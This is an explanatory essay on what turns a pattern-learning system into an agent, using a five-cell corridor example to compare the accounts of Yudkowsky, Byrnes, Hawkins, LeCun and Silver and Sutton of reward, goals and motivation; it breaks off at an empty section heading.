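# From pattern learning to agency: what motivation, goal selection and learning from reward add to a system that perceives

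## What a pattern learner has, and what an agent does besides

Pattern learning is the extraction of regularities from data. A program that has processed enough labelled photographs can name the animal in a new one, and a program fitted to decades of weather records can forecast tomorrow's rain. Agency is the capacity to act to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and it does not come automatically with pattern learning. The forecasting program does not act to change the weather, and greater accuracy would not make it prefer one kind of weather to another. Animals perceive, predict and act with a single nervous system, which makes it hard to separate these abilities. Engineers often build systems that only perceive or only predict, so what they would have to add to make an agent is a practical question for them. Neuroscientists and philosophers have asked much the same question about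 minds. Their answers differ a good deal, and some hold that nothing needs to be added.

### The parts

A *perception system* turns sensory input into a description of the current situation, such as "a cup near the edge of a table". The system may learn the features it uses in this description from data, which is called *representation learning*. This learning is often *self-supervised*, meaning that it uses no labels or rewards. The training procedure hides part of the data, or what comes next, and corrects the learner according to its error in predicting what was hidden. A *world model* is a learned predictor of the state that follows a given state and action. It predicts what will happen to the cup if somebody pushes it, as well as if nobody touches it.

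A system could have all of this working perfectly and still never act. To act, it needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation (and for each goal, if the policy takes goals as input), or a *planner*, a procedure that searches the world model for actions leading to a wanted outcome. It is harder to say what makes an outcome "wanted". A *goal* is a represented outcome that guides which actions the system takes. *Reward* is a number the learner receives after acting, and training adjusts the learner to increase the total over time. *Value* is the total future reward expected from a situation, with later reward given less weight. *Reinforcement learning* changes a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Motivation* is the broadest of these terms and means whatever makes some outcomes count as better than others for the system and causes it to act. It may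 come from a reward signal or from hunger, for example.

### A corridor of five cells

A toy example keeps these parts separate. Five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right, and the run ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. Its perception system always correctly identifies the agent's current cell. Its world model is also perfect and consists of six predictions, one for a step in each direction from each of the three inner cells.

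Nothing on the card favours a direction. Now let entering cell 5 bring a reward of 1 and every other step bring 0, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by 0.9, the *discount*. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ after the second and so on, a course of action is worth

r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + 0.729 r₄ + …

Going right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with nothing, then to cell 5 with 1, which makes 0.9. Going left leads to cell 2, and the best the agent can do from there is to turn round and walk back through cells 3 and 4. The reward then arrives on the fourth step and is worth 0.729. So the agent goes right. Other placements of the reward give other answers:

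| Where the reward of 1 lies | Worth of going right from cell 3 | Worth of going left from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Cell 1 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Both ends | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |

The six predictions are the same in every row. Moving the reward reverses the choice, and removing it leaves every action in every cell tied at zero, no matter how good the model is.

The discount is also part of the motivation. Without it, going left and coming back is worth as much as going straight to cell 5, since the reward is 1 either way. Even with a perfect model, an agent with no preference for sooner over later could pace between cells 3 and 4 indefinitely without ever taking a step it values less than another.

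The corridor also shows the difference between a policy and a planner. While the reward is in cell 5, a policy that stores "right" for each of the three inner cells does as well as any planner. If the reward moves to cell 1, that policy still goes right, whereas a planner that learns of the change can use the same six predictions to go left. A policy that takes the goal as input needs six entries and handles both cases, provided something tells it which end to aim for. A system can also act well without a world model. When a reinforcement learner that lacks one happens to step from cell 4 into cell 5, it raises its estimate for that step towards 1. On later visits its estimate for stepping right from cell 3 rises towards 0.9, and the estimates spread back down the corridor until the learner walks right from anywhere. It then prefers right in practice, but it still can't say what lies to its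 left.

### Four grades of binding

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter on how one might design a general artificial mind, describes a more gradual progression from knowing to acting than the corridor does, where the only difference seems to be whether there is a reward. The chapter grades models by how tightly they bind to the thing they model, and each grade passes a harder test than the one below it.

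The lowest grade is a *sensory* binding, a mapping between something in the model and some feature of the world. The corridor agent has one if an internal state takes the value 3 whenever the agent stands in cell 3. Yudkowsky is wary of this grade because, without a test of usefulness, the mapping may exist mostly in the mind of the person who claims to have found it. A *predictive* binding is harder to fake, because the model must correctly predict future sensory input, such as the sight of cell 4 after a step to the right. In a *decisive* binding, the model predicts the effects of several possible actions, and the system chooses the one with the best result under some goal system. In a *manipulative* binding, the system describes a desirable future and invents a sequence of actions that leads there, including actions that nobody listed beforehand.

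Five cells are hardly enough to tell the top two grades apart, since an agent with two possible steps can try both in its model. With twenty steps, there are more than a million sequences to try. Yudkowsky makes the point by distinguishing kinds of variable. An agent can search exhaustively when its action comes from a small fixed set, but not when the action is patterned, such as typing a particular string of letters. Seven lower-case letters already allow about eight billion strings. Reasoning backward helps. To be in cell 5, the agent must first be in cell 4, and to be in cell 4 it must step right from cell 3, where it is now.

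To move from the predictive rung to the decisive one, a system needs a model that takes its own actions into account and a goal system that ranks the results. The first is more modelling, but no amount of modelling provides the second. Moving from decisive to manipulative requires better search and invention, but no further motive. Agency therefore comes in degrees of competence, while the ranking of outcomes enters specifically at the decisive rung.

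Yudkowsky's account of that ranking stays close to the classical one. Some events or states have intrinsic utility. The total utility of an event is its own intrinsic utility plus the intrinsic utilities of the events it leads to, each multiplied by its probability. Apart from the discount, this is the same as value in the corridor example. Cell 4 has no intrinsic utility, but it leads to cell 5, so it inherits desirability and becomes a subgoal. It is desirable only when it can be expected to lead to cell 5. If the door to cell 5 shuts after ten steps, reaching cell 4 on the eleventh is a special case in which nothing good follows, and an agent that has come to want cell 4 for its own sake will be making a mistake.

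Desirability thus rests on prediction, but Yudkowsky argues that planning is a different activity. Prediction usually runs forward from a definite state, whereas planning often runs backward from an outcome through a space of possible futures. Desirability is also comparative. If doing A and not doing A both lead to the same end, a predictor can be more confident of that end, but a planner has no more reason to do A. In the row of the table with reward at both ends, for example, a stroll in either direction from cell 3 reaches a reward in two steps, so the certainty of a reward gives no reason to choose one direction over the other.

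Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that planning requires knowing what causes what, while prediction can rely on any reliable sign. Suppose a lamp lights whenever somebody steps into cell 4, and most people who get that far walk on into cell 5. The lamp is then an excellent predictor of arrivals in cell 5, but an agent that switches it on by hand gets no nearer to that cell. Yudkowsky observes that experiments in manipulation tend to identify causal links in a way that predictive tests do not. The phrase "perfect world model" therefore needs some qualification, because a learner that only watches recordings may predict them without error and still be wrong about what its own interventions would do. An agent may need to act to learn the causal model it needs for planning.

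Yudkowsky is equally strict about what counts as a goal. He calls a question a "thought magnet" and a goal an "action magnet", and he counts a description of an outcome as a goal only when it affects actual decisions and actions. A line in the corridor agent's memory that reads "aim for cell 5" is not a goal if the agent never uses it in choosing a step. The purpose of whatever built a system also does not automatically become the system's own. The sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, but it does not operate in the mind as a subgoal of reproduction, and he cites contraception as the evidence.

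*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, an essay on when training or evolution would favour the building blocks of agency, also treats agency as a matter of degree. It uses a different measure, counting a system as more of an agent the more closely it fits its behaviour to the details of the situation it is in. The essay argues that an agent needs at least an internal goal, a world model, and a way of running the model repeatedly while searching for good actions. Its scale runs from look-up tables, which have the whole policy loaded in advance, through language models that adjust to a few examples in their input, to humans and then to an idealised agent that works out its response to each situation afresh. The three-entry rule for the corridor is at the bottom of this scale and the planner is well above it, even when the two take identical steps.

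The essay also argues that some environments force a system up the scale. It assumes that actions which do well in one situation tend to do well in similar ones. A system with limited memory can then store good responses and interpolate between them, as long as new situations are close enough to the stored ones. If the environment is too varied for any set of responses that fits in memory, interpolation fails and some part of the system has to model the world. This is a plausible account of where world models come from, but it is theoretical and the essay reports no experiment. It also does not account for agency. The essay says explicitly that the need for goal-directed search does not follow in the same way, since something more like a calculator might get from a model of the situation to the right action. The essay also defines a good action from the start by a utility function over the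 environment, so its derivation assumes a ranking of outcomes and cannot explain where one comes from.

### Why accuracy cannot choose an action

There is a short argument that prediction alone cannot rank actions. Self-supervised learning does rank hypotheses, keeping those that predict well and discarding those that predict badly. If it could rank actions the same way, a pattern learner would need no further motive.

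The corridor agent could have two hypotheses about its next step, "I will go left" and "I will go right", and legs that carry out whichever one is active. The active hypothesis would then always be correct, so each would have a prediction error of zero. A learning rule that selects for accuracy would keep both and have no basis for preferring either, although one leads to cell 5 and the other leads away from it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, calls such hypotheses self-fulfilling.

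Byrnes describes the mechanism for a human toe in *Predictive coding and motor control* (2020). On his account, a single pattern of activity in the middle layers of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, sends signals to two lower regions. It sets up a prediction of how the wiggling toe will feel in one region and triggers the motor commands that wiggle it in the other, so the prediction and the command are the same neural code. The cortex proposes many candidate codes and drops those whose predictions keep failing, which leaves codes that issue a prediction together with the commands that make it true. Many survive, because there are many ways to move a toe. Byrnes contrasts this with a person lying limp while a masseuse moves the toe. That person also predicts a wiggle, but with a code that isn't connected to the muscles, so the prediction can fail and can be judged by its accuracy. Byrnes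 offers this picture of the cortex tentatively and says he is still working it out, but the logical point doesn't depend on the anatomy.

However, the tie is exact only when the options are equally predictable. If cell 2 contains a light that flickers at random, a learner that avoids prediction error has a reason to go right, whether cell 5 holds food or a trap. Accuracy can rank actions only by how predictable their consequences are, and most of what agents pursue is something other than predictability.

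One response is to build the preference into the prediction. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, proposes that predictions about the body's position and movement directly produce the movements. *Radical predictive processing*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, extends the idea so that predictions also replace costs and rewards. A corridor agent built this way would firmly predict that it ends up in cell 5, and would walk right because that removes the mismatch between the prediction and its actual position. But the firmness of that prediction did not come from accuracy, because a firm prediction of cell 1 would have come true just as reliably.

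People dispute whether this differs from a reward in more than name. In the discussion under *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes's critique of the general theory behind Friston's proposal, a defender of the theory replies that the two kinds of agent can be translated into each other. Given a suitable reward function and inference method, the defender argues, a reward-driven agent behaves like one that keeps to its expected pattern of observations and actions. The defender adds that one cannot tell from behaviour alone which part of a reward-driven agent is responsible for what. For example, an agent that walks right may have its reward in cell 5 and a correct model, or its reward in cell 1 and a model that swaps left and right.

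Byrnes keeps beliefs and desires apart because they should change in response to different things. Suppose the agent expects cell 5 and finds itself in cell 2. It should correct the expectation if it was a forecast, but keep it and start walking if it was an aim. A system that stores both in the same form needs some way to tell which mismatches call for a new belief and which call for action, or it will drift into wishful thinking. Byrnes notes that people do this occasionally, but they don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a thick wad of cash. The translation between the two sorts of agent may well be mathematically sound, but the two sorts of mismatch still need to be treated differently.

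A system can also act on a preference without a motive of its own if it is trained to predict the behaviour of agents who have that preference. Suppose the training data are recordings of a thousand people in the corridor, 800 of whom turned right because they liked what was in cell 5. An accurate predictor gives "right" a probability of 0.8. If its output controls a pair of legs, it will mostly turn right, although nobody gave it a reward or a goal. Accuracy ranks the actions here because the predictor was trained on other people's steps, which its predictions could not change. The preference still originates in those people's liking for cell 5.

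### Five views of what is missing

Researchers who accept everything so far about the corridor can still disagree about minds and machines of any size. Their positions fall into five groups:

- Motivation is a separate part, with its own source, that evolution or a designer joins to a learned model of the world. Byrnes holds a version of this about the human brain.
- Learning from reward in a rich enough environment produces perception, prediction and planning along the way, because all of them help to collect more reward.
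- Prediction needs no separate motive, since a strong enough predictor acts by fulfilling its own predictions or by continuing the behaviour of the agents in its data.
- A system becomes a general agent only when it chooses its own goals, which calls for goal selection (a process that settles which of many possible goals to pursue now) and usually for intrinsic motivation, meaning reward that the learner computes inside itself, for novelty or for learning, with no outside task.
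- Motivation comes from bodily need, and outcomes can matter only to something that has to keep itself in working order.

They disagree about whether an agent can consist of modules, parts that each have their own job and training signal and that connect through a fixed interface. This is easy in the corridor, because the reward and the model identify cells by the same numbers. A model that has learned its own features from raw data has no such labels, so somebody or something has to connect "what is good" to whatever the model has learned to represent. They also disagree about whether learning from reward produces new concepts or behaviours, called novel pattern formation, or mostly selects among those that prediction has already produced. Finally, they disagree about whether a system with no goals of its own can be capable across the whole range of tasks that people can do, if every preference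 it acts on comes from its data or its user.

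## The view that motivation is a separate part joined to a learned model

In the corridor, the reward could move from one end to the other without changing any of the agent's predictions. Jeff Hawkins, Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes all believe that a general intelligence has, or should have, a similar separation. One part learns how the world works, and another, which does not learn, makes some outcomes better than others. They disagree about what the fixed part contains, and Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how it could use what the other part has learned.

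### Hawkins's map

Hawkins is a cofounder of Numenta, a company that tries to reverse engineer the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he writes that the neocortex contains almost no knowledge at birth and learns from experience a model of what objects there are, where they are and how they behave. Its regions look almost identical in detail, so he infers that they all use the same learning algorithm. Among the older brain structures, the brain stem controls breathing and heart rate, and the midbrain controls emotions and basic behaviours.

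In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins concludes that goals come from the "old brain", his name for everything outside the neocortex. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but provides no desire to go there. He illustrates the division with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that food has turned up before in two places, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, and it mentions the tigers as calmly as the river. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases cortisol and other chemicals that make the neocortex reject the route across the field.

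In the conversation, as in the corridor, routes are ranked outside the model. But Hawkins's account of the neocortex fits the comparison to a map poorly. He says that the neocortex generates motor commands, which a map doesn't do, and that it learns mainly through movement. Somebody who meets a stapler for the first time turns it over, pushes it and watches what changes. Something therefore has to get the body moving before there is much of a model, so motivation can't simply be added once learning is finished. Another assumption in the conversation is that an old brain with no such model can understand the word "tiger". Hawkins nevertheless concludes that a machine copied from the neocortex alone would have no goals and would therefore be safe.

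### LeCun's six modules

The engineering version of the view comes from LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides an agent into six modules. The *perception* module estimates the current state of the world, and the *world model* predicts future states and fills in what perception misses. The *cost* module reduces any state, actual or predicted, to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. This number is in effect reward with the sign reversed. The *actor* looks for actions that keep it low. A *short-term memory* records states and their costs, and a *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task. LeCun (2023) presented the same six modules under the name "objective-driven AI".

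One round of deliberate planning has seven steps:

1. Perception turns the sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, and the cost module computes the cost of that state.
2. The actor puts forward a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states s₁, s₂, …, s_T that those actions would produce.
4. The cost module computes a cost C for each predicted state and adds them up: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).
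5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the prediction and costing repeat until it has found a cheap sequence.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest of the plan.
7. Memory stores the states and their costs for later training, and the next round begins from whatever the agent now perceives.

We can work through this by hand with the corridor agent. Every cell has a cost of 1 except cell 5, which has a cost of 0. The agent is in cell 3 and plans two steps ahead.

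| Proposed steps | Predicted cells | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 4, 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Right, left | 4, 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Left, right | 2, 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Left, left | 2, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The agent chooses the sequence in the first row, so it steps right once and plans again from cell 4. With only four sequences, it can try them all. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so when the action is something like a steering angle, the actor can calculate how a small change in an early action would alter the final cost and adjust the action accordingly, instead of using trial and error.

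Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal, use this property to distinguish the design from reinforcement learning. Nobody can differentiate the real world, so a learner without a model has to take an action to find out its outcome. That works for games, which a computer can play many times in parallel, but on a road each trial takes time and a bad one can kill somebody. LeCun's agent contains its cost function, so it can predict a skid and calculate its cost without skidding.

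The cost module has two parts, a hard-wired *intrinsic cost* and a trainable *critic*. The intrinsic cost measures the immediate discomfort of a state. In a robot, it might rise with overheating, excessive force on a joint or a low battery, and fall when the robot stands up, is with people or encounters something new. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immune to learning and outside modification, since the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad. The critic predicts future intrinsic cost.

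To see why an agent needs a critic, suppose the corridor agent can plan only one step ahead. Cells 2 and 4 both have an intrinsic cost of 1, so the fixed half produces a tie. The critic can break the tie using memory. In the simplest form of training, it retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, then adjusts its estimate for that state to reduce the squared difference from the recorded cost. If the agent has walked right along the corridor before, the recorded cost is 0 one step after cell 4 and 1 one step after cell 2. Adding the critic's estimates of these later costs gives a total of 1 + 0 = 1 for stepping right and 1 + 1 = 2 for stepping left. LeCun compares the output of the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic's anticipation of it to fear and elation. He expects agents of this kind to have an equivalent of emotions.

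Low discomfort is still a vague thing to aim at, and the configurator is supposed to turn it into particular errands. It primes perception for the details that matter, sets up the world model for the situation and, most importantly, chooses subgoals. Each half of the cost is a weighted sum of simpler terms,

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_lTC_l(s),

where the IC terms are intrinsic, the TC terms belong to the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. One TC term might measure how far a nut is from sitting on its screw. Giving it a large weight makes fitting the nut the agent's current business.

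Large tasks need several layers of such costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the proposal, uses the example of a cook making crêpes. The high-level plan consists of steps such as mixing the ingredients, not movements. Each step becomes a condition for the level below. A cost measures how far the predicted state is from meeting that condition, and the lower level searches for movements that reduce the cost. LeCun does not know how a configurator would learn to break a task down this way, and calls it the most mysterious part of the design.

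The weights also complicate the claim that the intrinsic cost is fixed, because a configurator can switch off the pain term by giving it a weight of zero, even if the formula for pain never changes. LeCun recognises this danger and suggests allowing only simple reweighting of the intrinsic terms, which may include safety guardrails, and leaving more elaborate control to the critic. But even simple reweighting gives a learned module some control over a part that learning was not supposed to affect.

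LeCun argues for the separation mostly on practical grounds. An agent can use one world model for many tasks by changing only its cost functions, so what it learns about friction while driving is available when it carries a tray. An objective is also easier to write than a complete behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find another route when conditions change. These are good reasons to try the design, but the proposal is a position paper, and LeCun expects it to take many years to make such an agent work.

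### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes thinks evolution produced a similar arrangement. His *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post in a series on the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence, divides the brain into parts that *learn from scratch* and parts that don't. The outputs of a part that learns from scratch are useless to the animal at first and become useful through experience. These parts make up the *Learning Subsystem*, which he estimates is more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits.

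Byrnes likens those circuits to the part of a company's tax software that specifies which form to attach in which state. They raise goosebumps when the body is cold. When it is undernourished, they produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility. They also determine what the learning is for. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem could reward burying nuts, while a human's could reward gaining social status.

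Hawkins's contrast between old and new brain resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution stacked a mammalian layer on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees with neuroscientists that this history is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex half a billion years ago. His own division doesn't need one subsystem to be older. He holds that both are ancient and that the learning part grew enormously in some lineages. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 45 per cent of a crocodile's and 87 per cent of a human's. LeCun draws the boundary elsewhere, comparing his fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes counts among the parts that learn. The three agree much more about the division of labour than about the anatomy.

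Byrnes argues that drives are separable from intelligence, citing high-functioning sociopaths, whose social instincts are unusual. He says they can understand language, science and other people, make elaborate plans, and answer questions about honour correctly without being moved by it. He bases this partly on sociopaths he has known, which is weak evidence. It also shows only that intelligence survives a change of drives, not that it survives without any. Byrnes suspects that a learner needs some innate curiosity at the start, and something to direct it towards people and language. Without that direction, the learner might keep looking for deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

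Byrnes describes a loop between the two subsystems, while warning that this is his own view and not a consensus. The loop begins when the *Thought Generator*, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which may be a memory, an idea or an intention to stand up. This subsystem combines the roles of LeCun's actor and world model. What the person currently sees limits the possible thoughts, so someone looking at an empty desk cannot sincerely think that there is a cat on it.

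Hundreds or thousands of *Thought Assessors* then respond to the thought. Each has learned to predict one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, for tears or for the release of cortisol. Byrnes calls their combined output a *scorecard*. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on to produce an overall evaluation of the thought, its *valence*. A thought with positive valence gets stronger, persists and can start to control the muscles, while one with negative valence disappears and the Thought Generator produces another. The assessors then update their predictions based on what the Steering Subsystem actually does next.

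One of the assessors predicts valence, the same role that LeCun's critic plays. The Steering Subsystem can adopt this prediction or override it. Byrnes thinks it does the latter when a salt-starved animal meets a cue for a salty taste that it had learned to dread. The other assessors make this override possible because their outputs indicate more than whether a thought is good or bad.

Byrnes illustrates the loop with an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the kelp, the thought of turning right to a feeding reef replaces the thought of going left. If the new thought has lower valence, it fades, the old one returns and the fish goes left. He argues that the two options come one after the other because each thought involves neurons across much of the cortex, so two at once would interfere. He cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which seem to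 show the animals imagining one route and then the other. LeCun likewise gives his agent a single world model that handles one deliberate task at a time. In Byrnes's loop, valence also settles the choice between self-fulfilling hypotheses, which predictive accuracy could not do.

### From a taste to a plan

Byrnes traces how one innate drive leads to a deliberate plan to get a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. At the start of the example, the cortex has already built a model of the world that includes cakes, forks and bakeries. It could do this without much help from the Steering Subsystem because it can check its predictions against what happens. An animal has no such check on how it should divide its time between looking for food and looking for a mate. Only generations of survival and reproduction settle that, so Byrnes thinks the standard must be inherited.

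At the first bite, signals from the tongue go to both the cortex and the medulla, in the brainstem. Hard-wired circuits in the medulla trigger salivation, hormone release and other bodily reactions, all much stronger than the assessors had predicted. This prediction error corrects the assessors. Their inputs include the cortical neurons that were active as the fork approached, so the idea of eating prinsesstårta comes to trigger these reactions too.

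Two years later, the same person idly thinks of the cake, and the thought has a slightly positive valence. Thinking of a way to get a slice has a higher valence, deciding to get one a higher valence still, and bringing a forkful to the mouth the highest. The earlier thoughts have some value because the assessors have learned since infancy that musing about a good thing often leads to a plan for getting it, and that plans often lead to the thing itself. Value has spread backward, much as it did from cell 5 in the corridor. Each step from musing towards action raises the valence and therefore tends to last, so the person eventually phones a bakery.

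The last part of this account is the weakest. One reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should activate the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map, although only looking up the machine helps someone get the cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that separates workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the assessors would learn to use it. He rewrote his account in January 2026 so that it no longer depends on what the signal is, and he says he has no rigorous model of this step. Another critic doubts that foresighted planning is involved at all and suggests that people learn from others to associate thinking about food with ordering it. Even then, something has to make the food worth ordering, and the experience of the first bite explains that fairly well.

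The same mechanism can produce conflict. Suppose the person feels sick on the day they have to order next week's cake. The thought of ordering it leads the assessors to predict eating, and the Steering Subsystem, which has information about the nausea, gives that thought a lower value. The person may still order the cake if the valence guess is strong enough. They may also order it because they think of being somebody with good foresight, a thought that has its own positive valence.

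On this account, the motivation to be prudent comes from the same source as appetite. Hawkins sometimes writes as if it didn't. Byrnes points out that in chapter 10 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model has no goals or values, but in chapter 16 he treats "we" as that model and the old brain as an ignorant brute that could ruin our hopes. If the model has no values, it can't hope for a better future or resent the brute. Byrnes resolves this by tracing every motivation, including the wish to rise above one's urges, back to the Steering Subsystem.

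### How a fixed circuit can use a learned concept

Cake is an easy case because the brainstem has its own access to taste, but popularity is harder to explain. A teenager's cortex can infer from who sits where at lunch that the others don't like her, but nothing in a general learning algorithm makes this bad. Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus could make it bad, since they issue the signals for reward and distress, but they have no concept of popularity and can't interpret what happens at lunch. Byrnes came across this puzzle through Hawkins, whose book, he says, doesn't solve it.

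Byrnes uses an example from mice to explain why the genome can't simply wire the popularity neurons to the distress circuit. A dark blob that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view often means an approaching bird, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when they see one. The visual cortex could not serve as the detector for this circuit. It may well learn to represent dark blobs, but experience decides which neurons do so, so the genome can't specify in advance which ones to connect. Mice therefore need a second visual system, in the brainstem, with a blob detector in a known place. Byrnes thinks this is why each subsystem has its own processing for sight, taste and smell. However, evolution could not have supplied a brainstem detector for debt or soy sauce.

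LeCun's robot has the same problem. Its intrinsic cost module has to stay fixed, but one of the module's inputs is a description of the world in features that the robot learns. An engineer can detect a low battery by running a wire from a gauge, at least for the present state, but there is no gauge for human pain, so a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the robot needs some way to find pain in the learned description.

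Byrnes's solution is the scorecard. An assessor can take inputs from anywhere in the cortex, and training determines which of them it relies on, but the genome fixed the meaning of its output in advance, such as "tears are likely soon". Byrnes's example is kittens shivering in cold rain. The neurons that represent this scene exist because they help the cortex interpret and predict. The assessor for crying also receives their activity and, after enough experience, learns to predict tears from it. The Steering Subsystem then gets a prediction of crying that its circuits can use without any concept of a kitten. People can therefore have the same scorecard entries even if they have learned very different things.

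This explains how a circuit could respond to concepts it does not contain. But an assessor learns only if the Steering Subsystem sometimes produces the signal it is trying to predict. The first bite of cake produces that signal, but for popularity, something innate has to react to social success or failure before the child understands either. One reader of Byrnes proposed a set of simple detectors for smiles, glares, shouting and blows, to which the cortex gradually links richer ideas such as a rival or a college degree. Byrnes replied that he was thinking along much the same lines and that many details were missing. In the version revised in January 2026, he still says that nobody knows how the brain implements its social drives. So far, there is only a rough idea of what first produces the signal for the motives that Hawkins's picture left most puzzling.

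The translation can also go wrong. Byrnes imagines a robot that is building a colony on Mars and has run out of lubricant for a gear in its oxygen machine. It will search for more only if its fixed judge approves of thoughts about lubricant. The judge can't interpret the pattern that represents lubricant, so it must store a mark of approval against that pattern because it appeared in a plan for something already approved. The mark can remain after the reason for it is gone, as when Yudkowsky's agent still wants cell 4 after the door to cell 5 has shut.

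A cleverer judge might make fewer mistakes, and one reader suggested using a large neural network trained only to recognise good and bad patterns, with no motives of its own. Byrnes had assumed a simple judge because one that understood the world as the learner does would also need a motivation, which would raise the same problem again. He accepted that such a network might avoid this regress, but asked what examples anyone would train it on.

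### Whether the parts are separate at all

Another reader concluded from the popularity puzzle that, contrary to Byrnes's view, cognition and motivation may not be separate modules. If they were, the part that understands would have no preferences and the part with preferences would have no understanding. Byrnes replied that a puzzle without an obvious solution is weak evidence against a theory, and that he had found a passable, if vague, explanation of social instincts almost as soon as he looked for one. To clarify what he considers separate, he gave the example of the thought "I really want to get out of debt", in which connections in the cortex store what getting out of debt means and connections in the striatum store the fact that it is wanted. He added that the two are very closely interconnected.

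His main argument is that nothing in a learner that begins blank makes friendship good and lion attacks bad rather than the reverse. Something other than the learning algorithm has to supply the difference, and he thinks that in animals it must be hard-wired.

A third reader accepted this but still saw room for disagreement, since a learner that needs outside evaluation to get started might later learn to evaluate for itself. Byrnes's own model largely allows for this. The striatum belongs to his Learning Subsystem, the values stored there are learned, and the Steering Subsystem often just uses the guess that comes from them. Valence also affects which thoughts survive, and so which ideas a person develops. An adult's knowledge and values have therefore shaped each other for decades, even if the standard behind the values came from elsewhere. This would make it hard to extract the knowledge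 without the values, and Byrnes doubts that a cortex without rewards would be very capable.

Byrnes also concludes slightly more from the blank learner than the argument supports. It shows that preferences must come from outside the learning algorithm, but they don't have to come from a fixed module in the same system. The predictor trained on recordings of people in the corridor also began blank, and it got its preference from those people.

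## The view that learning from reward produces the other abilities

Hawkins, LeCun and Byrnes each start with a system that models the world and ask what should direct it. Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, start with reward. They expect that an agent learning to collect reward in a rich enough world will acquire the other abilities without anyone adding them as separate parts.

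### Goals as rewards, and abilities from rewards

The *reward hypothesis*, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces to Sutton in 2004, holds that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. The *reward-is-enough hypothesis* extends the claim from goals to abilities. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence, with everything we associate with it, serves the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. A reader can accept the first hypothesis and doubt the second, since a goal may be easy to write as a reward that is still too hard for any agent to learn from.

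The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about those places so that others don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need some grasp of language to predict future messes from conversation, and enough social skill to encourage small children to make less mess.

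Silver and his coauthors claim that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities in a complex world. Their hypothesis is stronger than the trivial claim that a designer could pick a reward to suit each ability, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever it names an object correctly. Their most extreme example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this extremely well, the agent might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

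The paper also holds that learning from reward explains abilities better than studying each one separately. An animal needs to distinguish crocodiles from logs, but the cost of a mistake depends on whether it is walking or swimming, and a system trained only to label pictures would learn nothing about that cost. Abilities that develop in service of one reward should also work together from the start. The paper agrees with the argument from the corridor that prediction gives no principle for selecting actions. It doubts that recorded behaviour can provide one, since even a very large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

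TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some merit, because if a squirrel turns out to lack some ability, a defender of the claim can always reply that its environment never demanded it. Lecture slides from McGill University describe the paper, more charitably, as a thought experiment. But the paper also conjectures that agents learning by trial and error to maximise reward will in practice become generally intelligent if their environment is rich enough, and this could turn out to be false. Whether it is plausible depends on how such learning works.

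### How a prediction error trains an agent

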